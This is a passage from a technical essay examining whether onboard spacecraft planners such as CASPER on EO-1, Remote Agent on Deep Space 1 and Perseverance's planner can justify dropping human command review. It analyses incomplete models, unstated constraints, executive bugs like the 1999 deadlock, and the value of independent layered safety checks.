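4. The scheduled contact began by switching the transceiver on, so CASPER found a conflict and deleted the contact.
5. The operators finished and switched the transceiver off. This cleared the way for later contacts, but CASPER didn't restore the deleted one, because adding a goal so close to its start time was risky.

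At the scheduled contact several hours after the operators intervened, the satellite didn't begin the commands that mission planners had requested.

CASPER received accurate information and followed its model correctly. Its prediction was wrong because the model did not represent what the operators would do next. Tran and colleagues suggest that CASPER could have waited before repairing a conflict so far in the future, and that the problem would then have disappeared by itself. They had started work on delaying such repairs, but it was still experimental and never flew on EO-1.

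The pre-flight tests could in principle have included such a case, because the simulator could change any parameter without a command. But NASA's list of 22 spacecraft parameters has no obvious entry for whether the transceiver is on.

Again, the team removed the constraint. Tran and colleagues concede this was "not ideal" but judged that it posed no risk to the spacecraft. That seems reasonable, since switching on a transceiver that is already on presumably changes nothing. The constraint described how contacts normally went, and there is no sign that it protected anything.

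### Too strict and too loose

It is tempting to count both cases as evidence against the premise that the model entails the requirements. They aren't, for a logical reason. Let M be the set of plans that the model allows, and R the set of plans that satisfy the stated rules. The premise is that every plan in M is also in R:

M ⊆ R

If a constraint is too strict, M excludes some plans that satisfy the rules, but every plan the model allows is still in R, so the premise holds. If a constraint is too loose, M includes a plan that breaks a rule, and the premise is false.

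Suppose an engineer mistypes Hyperion's 19-minute limit in the model. If the engineer enters 9 minutes, CASPER will reject a 12-minute operation that the flight rule allows. If the engineer enters 29, CASPER will accept a 25-minute operation that breaks the rule. Both would appear as modelling errors in a list of anomalies, but only the second undermines the case for dropping command review.

In both July and January the constraint was too strict, so neither error allowed a plan that broke a flight rule. But the errors show that the models didn't match the spacecraft, which is a good reason to doubt other parts of the models.

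The repairs put the premise at more risk than the errors did, because removing a constraint never shrinks M and usually adds plans that nobody has examined. In the July case, the team might have moved the check instead, so that the executive switched on the transceiver, read the current and voltage, and only then began to transmit. This would have kept whatever protection the original constraint was meant to give. The published accounts don't mention this option.

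Removing a constraint was also relatively easy. Chien and colleagues explain that they changed a model by uploading a file and restarting the autonomy software. To change the program itself, they had to patch code already on the satellite or upload a new release, which took three weeks, followed by days of checks. They count the ease of changing models as an advantage, and it is a big one when errors are discovered in flight. But it also means that a team under pressure to get contacts working again can delete a safety constraint more easily than fix a bug.

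Over the same period, the team focused its testing on whatever had changed, because it found that repeating the full test campaign for later releases took months "for little payoff". This works well for a new activity, which has a definite place in the model. A deleted constraint is harder to test this way, because the effects of deleting it can appear in any plan it used to prevent.

### Why the errors cost activities and not safety

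The published accounts mention lost images and missed contacts, but no damage to the satellite. The design surely explains part of this. When a condition isn't met, CASPER drops or moves the activity, and the executive delays the command or refuses to send it, so an incorrect condition tends to stop something from happening. Testing also contributed, because Cichy and colleagues considered a missed observation tolerable and a threat to the spacecraft unacceptable, and they used their limited time mainly to test for safety.

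People also notice some errors much more easily than others. A constraint that is too strict interferes with something people asked for. When a signal doesn't arrive at the expected minute, operators open the log files. A constraint that is too loose may cause no visible problem, because the plan satisfies the model, the executive's checks pass and the images arrive. With the mistyped limit of 29 minutes, nothing would look wrong until CASPER scheduled a long enough operation. Even then, Hyperion might have started out cool enough to avoid harm.

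The record of safe operation can't show which explanation matters more. By August 2005 the software had taken more than 3,000 images. If each image carried the same independent chance of damaging the satellite, 3,000 without damage would put that chance below about one in a thousand, with 95 percent confidence. But most of those images came from very similar plans, so they repeatedly tested the same few parts of the model. The estimate also covers only how often plans caused damage. A model can allow plans that break the rules for years without anyone requesting one.

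A missing or overly loose rule may first become apparent when another part of the system can't carry out the plan. In December 2004, mission planners gave two consecutive observations the same file number on EO-1's recorder, which required each number to be unique until someone erased the files. CASPER's onboard model didn't include this rule because expressing it required an optional part of the planning software, which the team had left out to save memory and reduce risk. CASPER accepted both observations, and the error became apparent only when the recorder couldn't store the second one. This time the team added a check to the ground program that prepared CASPER's goals.

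Sometimes the onboard checks miss an error in the planner's model. In August 2004, EO-1 performed a dark calibration, which measures an instrument's output when no light reaches it. The normal order is to stop the instruments and then the recorder. CASPER had scheduled the two commands so close together that the command to stop the recorder went out a couple of seconds before the instruments had stopped. The executive had a constraint against this, but its record of the instruments' state was out of date, so the check passed. The team corrected CASPER's model to schedule the recorder's command later.

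They found the mistake by analysing the sequence of commands, which is work that an onboard planner is supposed to make unnecessary. According to NASA's account, no contact had failed and no monitor had gone off. This kind of analysis also became rarer. Chien and colleagues describe how operators first monitored every aspect of the software's behaviour, then monitored it as they would a conventional mission, and then increasingly let it run without anyone watching.

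## Operating constraints that nobody wrote down

A planner can obey its model, and the model can contain every stated flight rule, but a plan may still harm the spacecraft in a way that no rule mentions. The argument for dropping command review therefore needs its third premise, that the stated requirements are complete and correct. Let R again be the set of plans that satisfy the stated rules, and let S be the set of plans that are safe and that operators would accept. The premise is then:

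R ⊆ S

This section covers plans that are in R but not in S because nobody stated the rule that would exclude them. This differs from cases where engineers encoded a stated rule wrongly or the planning language couldn't express it.

### Four kinds of missing rule

Operators sometimes know a rule that appears in no document. Suppose, to invent an example, that an operator of Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) once saw the recorder corrupt a file when a recording started too soon after a deletion, and has left 30 seconds between the two ever since. An engineer who happened to ask her about it could add the rule to the model in one line. Scientists on the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity had similar knowledge about their own observations. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues) mentions measurements of the atmosphere's opacity that had to be at least 30 minutes apart.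 The engineers couldn't foresee how such requirements would vary, so they built an editor for adding constraints to each day's plan.

When the operator in the example leaves, her colleagues may keep copying the 30-second gap from old sequences out of habit, without knowing the reason for it. Engineers can still encode the gap as a rule, but they can't tell whether 20 seconds would be enough, or whether the gap matters after every deletion. Temporary fixes probably create many such habits. Chien and colleagues write that when a flight test showed that EO-1's software or models needed updating, operators could almost always work around the problem. They uploaded only four versions of the software in about 18 months, so some workarounds lasted a long time. Encoding a habit as a rule can also cause problems, as when CASPER deleted a ground contact to satisfy a constraint that seems only to have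 described normal practice.

A preference can also make a legal plan unacceptable. Bresina and colleagues give the example of a rover whose battery must not fall below a minimum level, but whose operators would like more charge than that left at the end of the plan. A plan that ends exactly at the minimum breaks no rule. Engineers can encode the preference, but first somebody has to decide how much science to give up for a fuller battery.

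Finally, some hazards are unknown until a team encounters them. The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 and has used an onboard planner since October 2023, has a heater on its sample-handling arm. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports that switching the heater on or off puts extra mechanical load on the arm. That load could upset the arm's force measurements, trigger fault protection or damage hardware. The planner normally lets the rover sleep between activities to save energy, so to avoid the extra load, the team had to force the rover to stay awake across several of them. The team could not have found this constraint through interviews or a document search before anyone knew about the load.

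A more expressive planning language would help with none of these gaps, because the difficulty is knowing what to write in it.

### Comparing CASPER's sequences with the operators'

The EO-1 team had the best method in the published record for finding unwritten rules. Cichy and colleagues describe it roughly as follows:

1. Choose past science requests that represent a range of situations, and have CASPER plan them.
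2. Compare each result with the command sequence that the ground team really sent for the same request.
3. Investigate every significant difference. If CASPER put two commands in a different order, the operators may have been respecting a constraint that the model lacked.
4. Line up the operators' commands with the satellite's telemetry, to see what each command changed and exactly when, and look for differences from the telemetry that the autonomy software generated.
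5. Correct the model and repeat.

The team could also feed the recorded results of past commands into the autonomy software, which had to respond to what the satellite had actually done. Tran and colleagues add that people from several areas of operations, including guidance and instruments, reviewed the comparisons. After several rounds, the model matched the recorded results.

The great strength of this method is that it doesn't depend on anyone remembering a rule or thinking it worth mentioning. The operator with the 30-second gap might never bring it up in a review, but the gap appears in her sequences even if everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

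However, the method can find only constraints that past practice happened to respect in the cases compared. Suppose the recorder really does need 30 seconds after a deletion, and that CASPER's model doesn't include this. The comparison could go in several ways:

| Past request | Operators' gap | CASPER's gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording soon after a deletion | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | The difference reveals the missing rule |
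| Recording long after a deletion | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | No difference |
| Recording with no deletion | None | None | No difference |
| Recording soon after a deletion, on a day when the operators forgot the gap and were lucky | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | No difference, though both sequences break the rule |

The unwritten rule shows up only if it matters for that request, the operators followed it, and CASPER didn't. Even then, someone has to judge that the difference is significant, since two commands can often go in either order without harm.

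CASPER could also agree with the operators by accident. Say it is missing a constraint on the order of two commands, and has an independent 50 percent chance of choosing the wrong order each time. Five comparisons would then expose the gap with this probability:

1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97%

That is reassuring, but the five agreements are probably not independent. A planner's heuristics may well favour the same order every time, in which case five agreements are little better as evidence than one.

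The archive also lacked the examples the team most needed. Operators had never been able to follow up an image as quickly as the autonomy software was meant to, so the archive had no sequences of that kind for CASPER to match.

Cichy and colleagues knew that testing against past sequences "would not be enough", so they also generated new test cases by computer. But operators had never written sequences for these cases, so the team had nothing to compare the planner's output with, and that comparison had been its best source of unwritten rules. The team could have asked operators to write sequences by hand for a sample of the new cases. This would have been slow, but it would have extended the comparison to situations outside the archive.

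### Why no test against the rules can show that they are complete

The Remote Agent's testers conceded that their requirements might be incomplete, even though spacecraft engineers had reviewed them. Smith and colleagues write that the field needed methods for dealing with this, but they don't propose any.

More testing of the same kind would not have solved the problem. Two spacecraft could have identical rules, models and planners, yet running a certain heater and the recorder together might damage the recorder on only one of them. If no rule covers that combination, any test that checks plans against the rules will give the same results for both spacecraft. Engineers couldn't tell from a perfect score which spacecraft they had, however many cases they ran.

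To tell the two apart, the engineers need information from outside the list of rules. It might come from an expert who knows the recorder, a simulator built without the planner's model, or the spacecraft itself. EO-1's safety review drew on experts, but it could cover only the hazards they thought of.

The test coverage measures that Smith and colleagues propose have the same limitation. One would count how many of the model's constraints a set of tests exercises. Another would analyse the model to find goals that interact, such as two goals that both draw power, and test them together. Both would help engineers find errors in the model and the planner, but tests could exercise every constraint in a model that lacked half the constraints it needed. And if the model doesn't represent an interaction between two goals, the analysis won't identify them as a pair to test.

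Tran and colleagues designed the EO-1 software with redundant means to enforce "all known spacecraft operations constraints". Their careful wording leaves out constraints the team didn't know about, and enforcing the known ones is probably the most that any such team could claim.

### Arrangements that nobody has tried

A missing rule is more dangerous when a planner writes the command sequence than when a person does. People usually start from a sequence that worked before, so they may avoid hazards they do not know about. A planner can use any arrangement of commands that its model allows.

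Suppose that five activities prepare the spacecraft for an image, and the model puts no constraint on their order. The number of possible orders is:

5! = 120

If operators have always run five activities in the same order, years of successful flights are evidence about only one of the 120 possible orders. Now suppose that running activity A before activity B damages an instrument. A comes before B in half of the orders, so a planner that chose among them at random would have an even chance of causing the damage on its first attempt. Operators who always ran B first might never have discovered the problem. Real models fix much of the order, and real planners don't choose evenly, so the risk from any one missing constraint would normally be lower. Still, a planner has to make some choices for reasons unrelated to the hardware. Bresina and colleagues describe a flight rule against moving a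 rover's arm while the rover drives. Their planner complied by putting the two activities in what they call an "arbitrary" order.

In conventional practice, novelty in a command sequence is a reason for extra caution. JPL requires engineers to run non-standard parts of a critical sequence on a testbed, even if every command in them is legal. An onboard planner routinely produces new arrangements of commands, and these trigger no extra test.

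One remedy is to give the planner less freedom at first, as Waldram says Perseverance's team did. In the first stage, activities could start early or late and take more or less time than expected, but they stayed in the order people had chosen. In the second stage, the planner could also reorder activities within limits users had set, or add optional ones when the rover had time and energy to spare. The first stage saved energy while exposing the rover to few new combinations, but the team was still keen to lift the restrictions because they prevented much of the benefit.

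By 29 January 2025, the system had executed 257 plans covering 429 Martian days. Waldram counts 25 incident reports connected with the new way of operating, and notes that the team caught far more of the problems on the ground than on the rover. He lists causes including inconsistent power models and an error in encoding which activities could run in parallel. He doesn't say how many of the reports, if any, involved a constraint that nobody had stated. This record is encouraging for gradual introduction, but it can't show that the rules are now complete.

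Established practice is also not always best. The planner once ran an optional observation of dust devils two hours earlier than planned, which pleased a scientist because the new time was better for seeing them.

### Legal plans that rover operators didn't want

The clearest evidence that the written rules left something out comes from planning on the ground. MAPGEN, the software that helped people plan each day's activities for Spirit and Opportunity, enforced the applicable constraints and flight rules. Scientists deliberately asked for more observations than would fit, and an operator could press "plan everything" to get a legal plan containing nearly as many observations as possible.

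Operators rarely used the automatic plans, and Bresina and colleagues give two reasons. The plans had no intuitive structure, so the operator found them hard to explain at the daily meeting where scientists and mission specialists criticised the plan and decided whether to accept it, sometimes with small changes. The plans were also often worse by standards that nobody had encoded. Operators preferred to add a few observations at a time, adjusting the plan as it grew. The result was similar, but they understood it and had shaped it.

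The designers considered it infeasible to encode everything that made a plan good. The missing knowledge included which combination of cancelled observations would do the least harm to the science, how a plan's use of resources should vary over the day, and how hard the plan would be to turn into commands.

This is good evidence that following the rules didn't make a plan acceptable, but weaker evidence about safety. Bresina and colleagues don't report how many automatic plans operators rejected or describe any that would have damaged a rover. The experience with MAPGEN comes close to refuting the third premise if "requirements" means everything operators want from a plan. If it means only what keeps the spacecraft safe, most of these preferences don't count against the premise, although keeping some charge in the battery is arguably a safety concern too.

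The designers started work on encoding some of the preferences. MAPGEN let a scientist require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but not say that wider spacing was better. Adding a score for each preference would solve that problem and raise another, because the planner then has to combine the scores. Suppose two legal plans score as follows, where 1 is ideal:

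| | Image spacing | Time of day | Battery | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

A planner that maximises the total score chooses plan A, while one that maximises the lowest score chooses plan B. Bresina and colleagues were considering both methods and two others. Choosing among the four is a judgement about what makes a good plan, which somebody has to make and write down.

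Perseverance's planner produced plans that satisfied their constraints but still surprised operators. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that the planner nearly always starts an activity as early as its constraints permit, even when this wastes energy. An experienced operator might expect a start time that saves heating or lets the rover sleep longer. The team trained people to expect the early starts, and recommended ground software that would optimise energy use within the times that people allowed. In effect, operators learned to change the constraints they gave the planner so that it would produce the plan they wanted.

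Software may not check even the written rules. According to the same presentation, automated checks covered about 60 of Perseverance's roughly 800 flight rules around the time of the landing, and people handled the rest largely by hand.

### Extracting constraints from people, text and failures

The obvious way to find unwritten rules is to ask the people who work on the mission. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) used interviews with scientists and engineers from two Mars surface missions to study how they passed constraints and intentions to one another. Hazelrig and colleagues found that users know what they want and that "the trick is to get them to be upfront about it". Perseverance's team held exercises in which operators wrote constraints for several kinds of plan, months before the planner took control. The team also let them practise with the new planning interface while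 the rover still ran conventional sequences. These methods should bring out much of what people know but have never had to state, though not constraints they don't know about.

Much of the recent work uses language models and mostly starts from requirements that somebody has already put into words. *PLUTO* (2026) and *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models* (2026) both turn written requirements into mathematical constraints on a spacecraft's path, so users aren't limited to a list of constraints that engineers prepared in advance. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) studies models that look up passages in mission documents. These models could help an engineer find a rule in an old report, but not one that nobody wrote down.

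*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for planning how one spacecraft approaches another, addresses the gap more directly. It starts from the premise that a command in ordinary language usually states only part of what a planner needs, and that expertise has to supply the rest. A language model extracts what the command states, and later stages fill in the missing decisions and compute the path. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) gives results for the first step. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, recovered the exact specification for 75 percent of 100 commands. The figure rose to 88 percent when a checking program pointed out errors and the model revised its answer twice, but further revisions didn't help. The model still got about one command in eight wrong, even though it only had to extract constraints that people had stated. New commands might well be harder, since these had been used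 to develop the system. An answer in the correct form but with the wrong meaning could also pass the check.

*GUIDE* (2026) has a language model write operating rules after failures in a simulation, so nobody has to state them first. In the simulation, one spacecraft pursues a target while avoiding a guard. In one run, the pursuer kept thrusting forward as the guard closed from about 230 metres to 17 in under 12 seconds. The resulting rule requires the pursuer to stop its approach and move sideways or vertically whenever the guard is closing and within about 220 metres.

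This is a sensible rule that no person had to think of, though its threshold seems to come from a single episode and may be too strict or too loose. Producing the rule also required a failure, which does little harm in a simulation because the pursuer can start again. But a simulator can produce only the kinds of failure its programmers built into it. If nobody knew that switching a heater puts load on a rover's arm, the simulation would leave out that load, and the language model would have no failure from which to write the rule.

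## From plan to executed command

The fourth premise of the argument for dropping command review is that the spacecraft executes what the planner planned. On both Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), the executive sent the commands and had to settle many details that the plan left open.

### What the plan leaves out

One task in Deep Space 1's plans was to take a set of navigation images. Bernard and colleagues explain that the executive turned this task into a series of camera commands while checking that the camera stayed on throughout. The planner's model had no tokens for the individual pictures.

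Programmers wrote these expansions as scripts, and a script could contain several methods for the same task. For thrusting, the method depended on what the ion engine was doing when the task began:

| State of the engine | What the script does |
|---|---|
| In standby | Switches on a supporting device if necessary, sets the thrust level, waits for confirmation, then changes the attitude control mode |
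| Already thrusting | Sets the new thrust level |
| Anything else | Reports a failure |

The change of attitude control mode appears to hand steering over to the engine, so it presumably has to wait until the engine is producing thrust. The plan represents thrusting as a single token and does not record the order of these steps. If a programmer had swapped them by mistake, the planner would have produced the same plans, and the plan checker would have passed them.

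Some EO-1 activities required hundreds of commands, which the executive produced by running scripts that ran other scripts. According to Tran and colleagues, the executive checked each command's prerequisites before sending it, confirmed afterwards that the spacecraft had received it, and looked for its effect once enough time had passed. If the spacecraft wasn't ready, the executive could usually delay the command, though not indefinitely, because later commands depended on it.

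Keeping this detail out of the planner helped between February and April 1999, when Deep Space 1's team learned more about how the basic flight software worked and had to revise the executive's procedures. The changes didn't spread to the planner's model. But the same separation limits what a review of that model can cover. A reviewer who approved the model in January would have learned little about the commands the spacecraft would execute in May.

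The executive also chose exact times within the ranges that the Remote Agent's planner left open, which gave it room to deal with small faults. For example, if a task needed six minutes and had a ten-minute slot, the executive could spend up to four minutes resetting a device without disturbing the rest of the plan.

The plan doesn't contain such repair commands, and they can have side effects. On Deep Space 1, the mechanism that swivelled the engine and the one that turned the solar panels shared an electronics board, so resetting the board to fix the engine's mechanism also interrupted control of the panels. Bernard and colleagues use this example to argue that recovery software must consider the whole spacecraft before it fixes one part.

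### The engine that did not shut down

Deep Space 1 had an unrelated fault on 6 May 1999, and the recovery left only one week for the Remote Agent. To give the two-day run the best chance, mission managers skipped a 12-hour trial in which the executive would have carried out a plan made on the ground. The trial would not have used the ion engine, so it might not have revealed the problem that followed.

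The two-day run began on 17 May and went well for most of a day. The planner produced a plan, then a new one after a simulated fault in the camera's switch. The spacecraft turned to photograph asteroids and started its engine. At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop thrusting.

Telemetry showed that the spacecraft was healthy and that the Remote Agent was still running but had stopped carrying out the plan. The team could quickly rule out an aborted plan or a single missing command, although a display of the plan's progress gave some wrong information because its designers hadn't allowed for missing telemetry. The executive still accepted direct commands from the ground, so the team used these to gather more evidence and then ended the run. The team estimated that the run had met 70 percent of the experiment's objectives.

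They found the cause by late afternoon. The executive ran many threads, parts of a program that run side by side, to handle several tasks at once. Two threads in the code that carried out plans had to exchange signals, but the programmers had left out a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads can't interrupt. With unlucky timing, the two threads would deadlock, each waiting forever for a signal that only the other could send.

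The plan included the end of the thrusting, but the executive never reached that step, so the planner was not at fault. The error could still have broken the 12-hour limit on thrusting. The planner enforced that limit with a running total, which offers no protection if the engine never receives the command to stop. The executive did have a task to stop the engine when a timer ran out, but this task was part of the same plan.

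Overnight, the team wrote a correction and prepared a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. The mission's managers accepted the run but not the correction, which they thought the team hadn't tested enough. They judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur in six hours. The Remote Agent therefore ran again on 21 May with a known bug, and the team had a procedure ready in case the deadlock recurred.

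The deadlock didn't recur, but when the engine was due to start, a message about its state was lost between the basic flight software and the Remote Agent. According to Nayak and colleagues, the Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence because it had no confirmation that the engine had changed state. From then on, its record of the engine didn't match the real engine. Repeating such messages at regular intervals would have prevented the mismatch, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

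The mismatch turned out to be harmless, and the run met the remaining objectives, bringing the total to 100 percent. Each objective was to demonstrate a capability, such as making a new plan after a failure, so the figure doesn't measure how reliably the software would carry out its plans.

### Finding the deadlock by formal analysis

The threads had passed through the same point thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that more than 300 hours of system tests had missed the bug.

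That is less surprising than it sounds. As Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, explains, threads can interleave differently each time a program runs, so a test that passes once may fail the next time with the same inputs. The number of possible orders is large even for small programs. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in this many ways:

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

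If the order of events that caused the deadlock came up once in 10,000 passes, 3,000 passes on the ground would have a 74 percent chance of never producing it. The deadlock may also have been more likely in flight than on the ground, since Havelund and colleagues report that it occurred in conditions the testers had not anticipated.

A model checker, by contrast, takes a simplified model of a program and explores every order in which the steps can happen, looking for one that violates a stated property. In April and May 1997, Havelund's group applied the model checker SPIN to part of the executive and found five errors. One only wasted time, but the other four were serious errors in how threads interacted, and the developers believed testing would not have found them.

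One of the four involved a monitoring thread. Tasks on the spacecraft depended on certain conditions, such as a device staying on, and the monitor had to interrupt a task if its condition failed. It slept until it received a signal that something had changed. SPIN found this sequence:

1. The monitor wakes, checks the conditions and finds nothing wrong.
2. It checks whether anything has changed in the meantime. Nothing has, so its next step is to sleep.
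3. Before it sleeps, a condition fails, and another part of the program sends the signal.
4. The monitor goes to sleep and waits for a signal that has already come.

The task then continues without the condition it depends on. Havelund's group recommended putting the final check and the start of the sleep in one critical section, so that nothing could happen between them.

The deadlock in flight came from the same pattern of error in a part of the executive that the 1997 analysis had not covered. A search for that pattern in the rest of the code might have found the error before launch.

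After the flight, the group tested whether formal analysis could have found the bug quickly, working without contact with the team that had diagnosed it. Some members picked out suspicious code, and others took three hours to write a two-page model of it in Java. An automatic translator converted the model for SPIN, which found the deadlock. The result was impressive, but the task was easier than searching for bugs before the flight because the group was looking for a failure that had already happened.

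The method is also laborious. In 1997 the group spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. A typical check in SPIN then took no more than about 20 seconds. The reduction can leave out a bug, and a property that holds for four components may fail for five. If SPIN finds no error in a model, engineers have good reason to trust the design more, but they have not proved that the flight code is correct.

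NASA has used the method selectively since then. Chien (2022) reports in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* that engineers ran SPIN on critical multithreaded code for the Curiosity rover. For the Perseverance rover's onboard planner, he mentions only static analysers, which scan code for common types of error.

Chien also reports that the Space Shuttle's flight software, which NASA tested unusually thoroughly, still had about 0.1 defects per thousand lines. At that rate, the more than 100,000 lines of EO-1's autonomy software would have contained at least ten defects. Some could easily have been in the executive, where a check of the plan wouldn't reveal them.

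### Successful steps that looked like failures

On 1 April 2004, the EO-1 team tested whether the satellite could respond to its own images. The satellite was supposed to photograph Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and prepare the image for analysis. One program would immediately identify snow, water, ice and land, and another would look for clouds an hour later. If the results exceeded a threshold set by scientists, the software would request more images of the bay.

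The satellite took and prepared the image successfully. But because of a bug in the basic flight software's timing code, the executive didn't receive confirmation in time and recorded the preparation as a failure. Neither analysis program could run without a prepared image, so CASPER found conflicts in its schedule. It deleted the cloud program but couldn't delete the snow and ice program, which it had already committed to running by locking it and sending it to the executive.

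The team can change the length of this cut-off, but the planner needs one because a repair takes time. Suppose a repair takes 20 seconds and CASPER commits to activities only five seconds ahead. An activity could start while CASPER was still rescheduling it, and the executive would then be carrying out one plan while CASPER prepared another. Committing 30 seconds ahead would avoid this, but CASPER could not then change an activity in response to a failure reported 25 seconds before it was due to start.

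In this case the executive checked the snow and ice program's prerequisites, found no record of a prepared image and blocked the command. Tran and colleagues present this as a success for their layered design, and it does show that a later check can stop an activity that the planner can no longer withdraw. But the image was ready, so the program would have run normally. Although the executive applied its rules correctly, the satellite lost the analysis and any further images it might have prompted.

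A similar problem occurred on 26 February 2005, after EO-1 had photographed an area in Peru. The executive commanded the cover of the Advanced Land Imager to close. The cover closed, but a spike in the processor's workload delayed the reading that would have confirmed this. The executive had the highest priority of any autonomy program, but every task in the basic flight software ran ahead of it. The executive treated the missing confirmation as a failure and repeated the command.

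The repetition was harmless because closing a closed cover does nothing. But if the executive repeated a command to turn the satellite by 10 degrees, the satellite could end up 10 degrees away from its target, although the plan called for only one turn. Somebody has to decide which commands are safe to repeat, and that decision is written in the executive's scripts, not in the plan.

Tran and colleagues suggest comparing several readings before concluding that a step has failed. For instance, one reading shows whether Hyperion's covers are open, and another shows how far. A second reading would help if the first were wrong, but would help less if the processor were too busy to handle either.

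In both cases the executive's information made a successful step look like a failure, so the executive blocked or repeated something harmless. Out-of-date information can also make an unfinished step look complete, as it did in the dark calibration of August 2004.

### Waiting without a plan

Deep Space 1 had a good way to handle a plan that its executive couldn't complete. The executive discarded the rest of the plan and put the spacecraft into an idle state called "RA standby". It then sent the planner the spacecraft's current state and requested a new plan. Planning took 50 to 90 minutes, and Bernard and colleagues write that the spacecraft stayed "idle in a safe configuration" during that time. The basic flight software didn't treat standby as a fault, so waiting did not trigger fault protection.

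This makes it tolerable for a planner to fail. Suppose that the planner failed at the 0.5 percent rate the team had calculated before the flight, that each failure cost 90 minutes and that the next attempt succeeded. The average delay per request for a plan would be:

0.005 × 90 minutes = 0.45 minutes

That matters very little during a quiet cruise between planets. If the spacecraft were about to fly past a comet, the same failure rate could mean a 1 in 200 chance of missing the encounter. Because the spacecraft can idle safely, the planner also never has to relax a constraint to produce a plan in time.

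But the spacecraft relied on the executive to enter standby, and on 18 May the executive deadlocked. The planner had already produced a valid plan, but the executive could neither finish it nor abandon it. People watching the telemetry noticed the problem and intervened. On a mission that contacted Earth only once a week, the engine could have kept running for days unless the basic flight software stopped it.

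## Are independent checks redundant when plans are correct by construction?

CASPER's plans satisfied the constraints in its model, but Earth Observing-1's executive checked many of the same constraints again before sending each command. At a lower level, fault protection applied its own limits. The value of these extra checks depends on what problems they could catch that the planner couldn't.

### The argument that a second check adds nothing

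A sound planner produces only plans that its domain model allows. A program that tests plans against the same model will therefore accept every plan the planner produces, and engineers who know this in advance learn nothing by running it.

The extra check can also delay commands or wrongly block them. EO-1's team had to remove several checks from time-critical commands because the checks made them late. In July 2004, a downlink failed to start because a mistaken constraint in the executive blocked it, even though the plan was correct. A spacecraft is better off without a check that sometimes blocks good plans and can never catch a bad one.

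This reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the planner's code has no bugs, that the model is right, and that the spacecraft is still in the state the planner predicted. Each of these assumptions can be false. The opposing view is that a check is useful to the extent that it can fail differently from the planner.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that one plan in 100 breaks a flight rule, and that a check misses one bad plan in ten for reasons unrelated to the planner's mistakes. The proportion of plans that are bad and get through is:

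0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that 30 percent of the bad plans come from mistakes in the domain model, and that the check uses the same model. It misses all of those, plus one in ten of the rest:

0.01 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.0037

A second check of the same kind, with independent lapses, only lowers this to about 0.0031. Adding more such checks can't bring the figure below 0.003, because they all share the model's mistakes. The real share of modelling mistakes may well be higher than 30 percent. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) write in the preface to *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, a collection of conference papers, that experience has shown most errors are in the domain models.

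### Two hazards and four layers

Cichy and colleagues print part of EO-1's safety review, covering two hazards. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Layer | Instruments overheat | Instruments face the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Match each switch-on command with the next switch-off and verify the gap | Verify where the spacecraft points while the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedule switch-on and switch-off together, within the time limit | Schedule manoeuvres only while the covers are closed |
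| Executive | Time how long the instrument has been on and switch it off if necessary | Refuse to run a manoeuvre script while the covers are open |
| Fault protection | Shut the instrument down if it stays on too long | Enter safe mode if the covers are open and the spacecraft points near the Sun |

The four layers in the overheating column apply the same rule to different things. Operations and the planner compare times in a list of commands or a plan, while the executive and fault protection measure elapsed time. If the switch-off command gets lost on its way to Hyperion, the plan still satisfies the 19-minute limit, so nobody reviewing it will find a fault. But the executive's timer keeps running, so the executive sends another switch-off command.

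In the column on the Sun, the layers use different rules. The planner and the executive enforce the rule about covers, which is a proxy for the danger, while operations and fault protection check where the spacecraft points. If a fault makes the satellite drift towards the Sun while it is taking an image, only fault protection responds, because the plan contains no manoeuvre then and the planner and the executive detect no violation. But fault protection may do nothing if the satellite's estimate of its direction is wrong, whereas closed covers protect the instruments wherever they point.

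Independence also depends on where each layer's numbers came from. In the earlier example, CASPER's model gives Hyperion's limit as 29 minutes instead of 19, so CASPER can schedule a 25-minute session. The executive will switch Hyperion off at 19 minutes if somebody entered its limit separately, but it will allow the full session if a program copied the limit from CASPER's model. Fault protection would still apply its own limit, because EO-1's engineers had written and tested it before the autonomy software existed.

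Even that separation was incomplete, because the modellers had taken constraints for CASPER and the executive from the fault protection documents. A wrong threshold in those documents could have ended up in all three layers.

The operations row counts against dropping command review. The safety analysis listed matching switch-on commands with switch-offs as a safeguard alongside the planner, and that matching is a review of commands.

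### Checks copied from the planner's model

The program that generated some of the executive's checks could translate three kinds of constraint in CASPER's model:

- If an activity used a resource, the program produced a check that enough of it was available.
- If an activity needed a certain state, the program produced a check of that state.
- If activities had to run in a fixed order, the program produced a script that ran them in that order.

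Tran and colleagues call these "redundant checks" and say they were meant to make the software more reliable. The check on the recorder's files illustrates how far they could do that. Before a recording starts, the executive adds the number of files the recording will create to the number already on the recorder, and blocks the recording if the total exceeds 63.

Suppose CASPER predicts that the recorder will hold 58 files and schedules a recording that creates four more. Before that recording starts, operators make another one that adds three files. The executive counts 61 files, calculates that the scheduled recording would bring the total to 65, which is over the limit, and blocks the command. The check applies the same rule as the planner but uses a newer file count, so it can catch a violation caused by changes made after planning.

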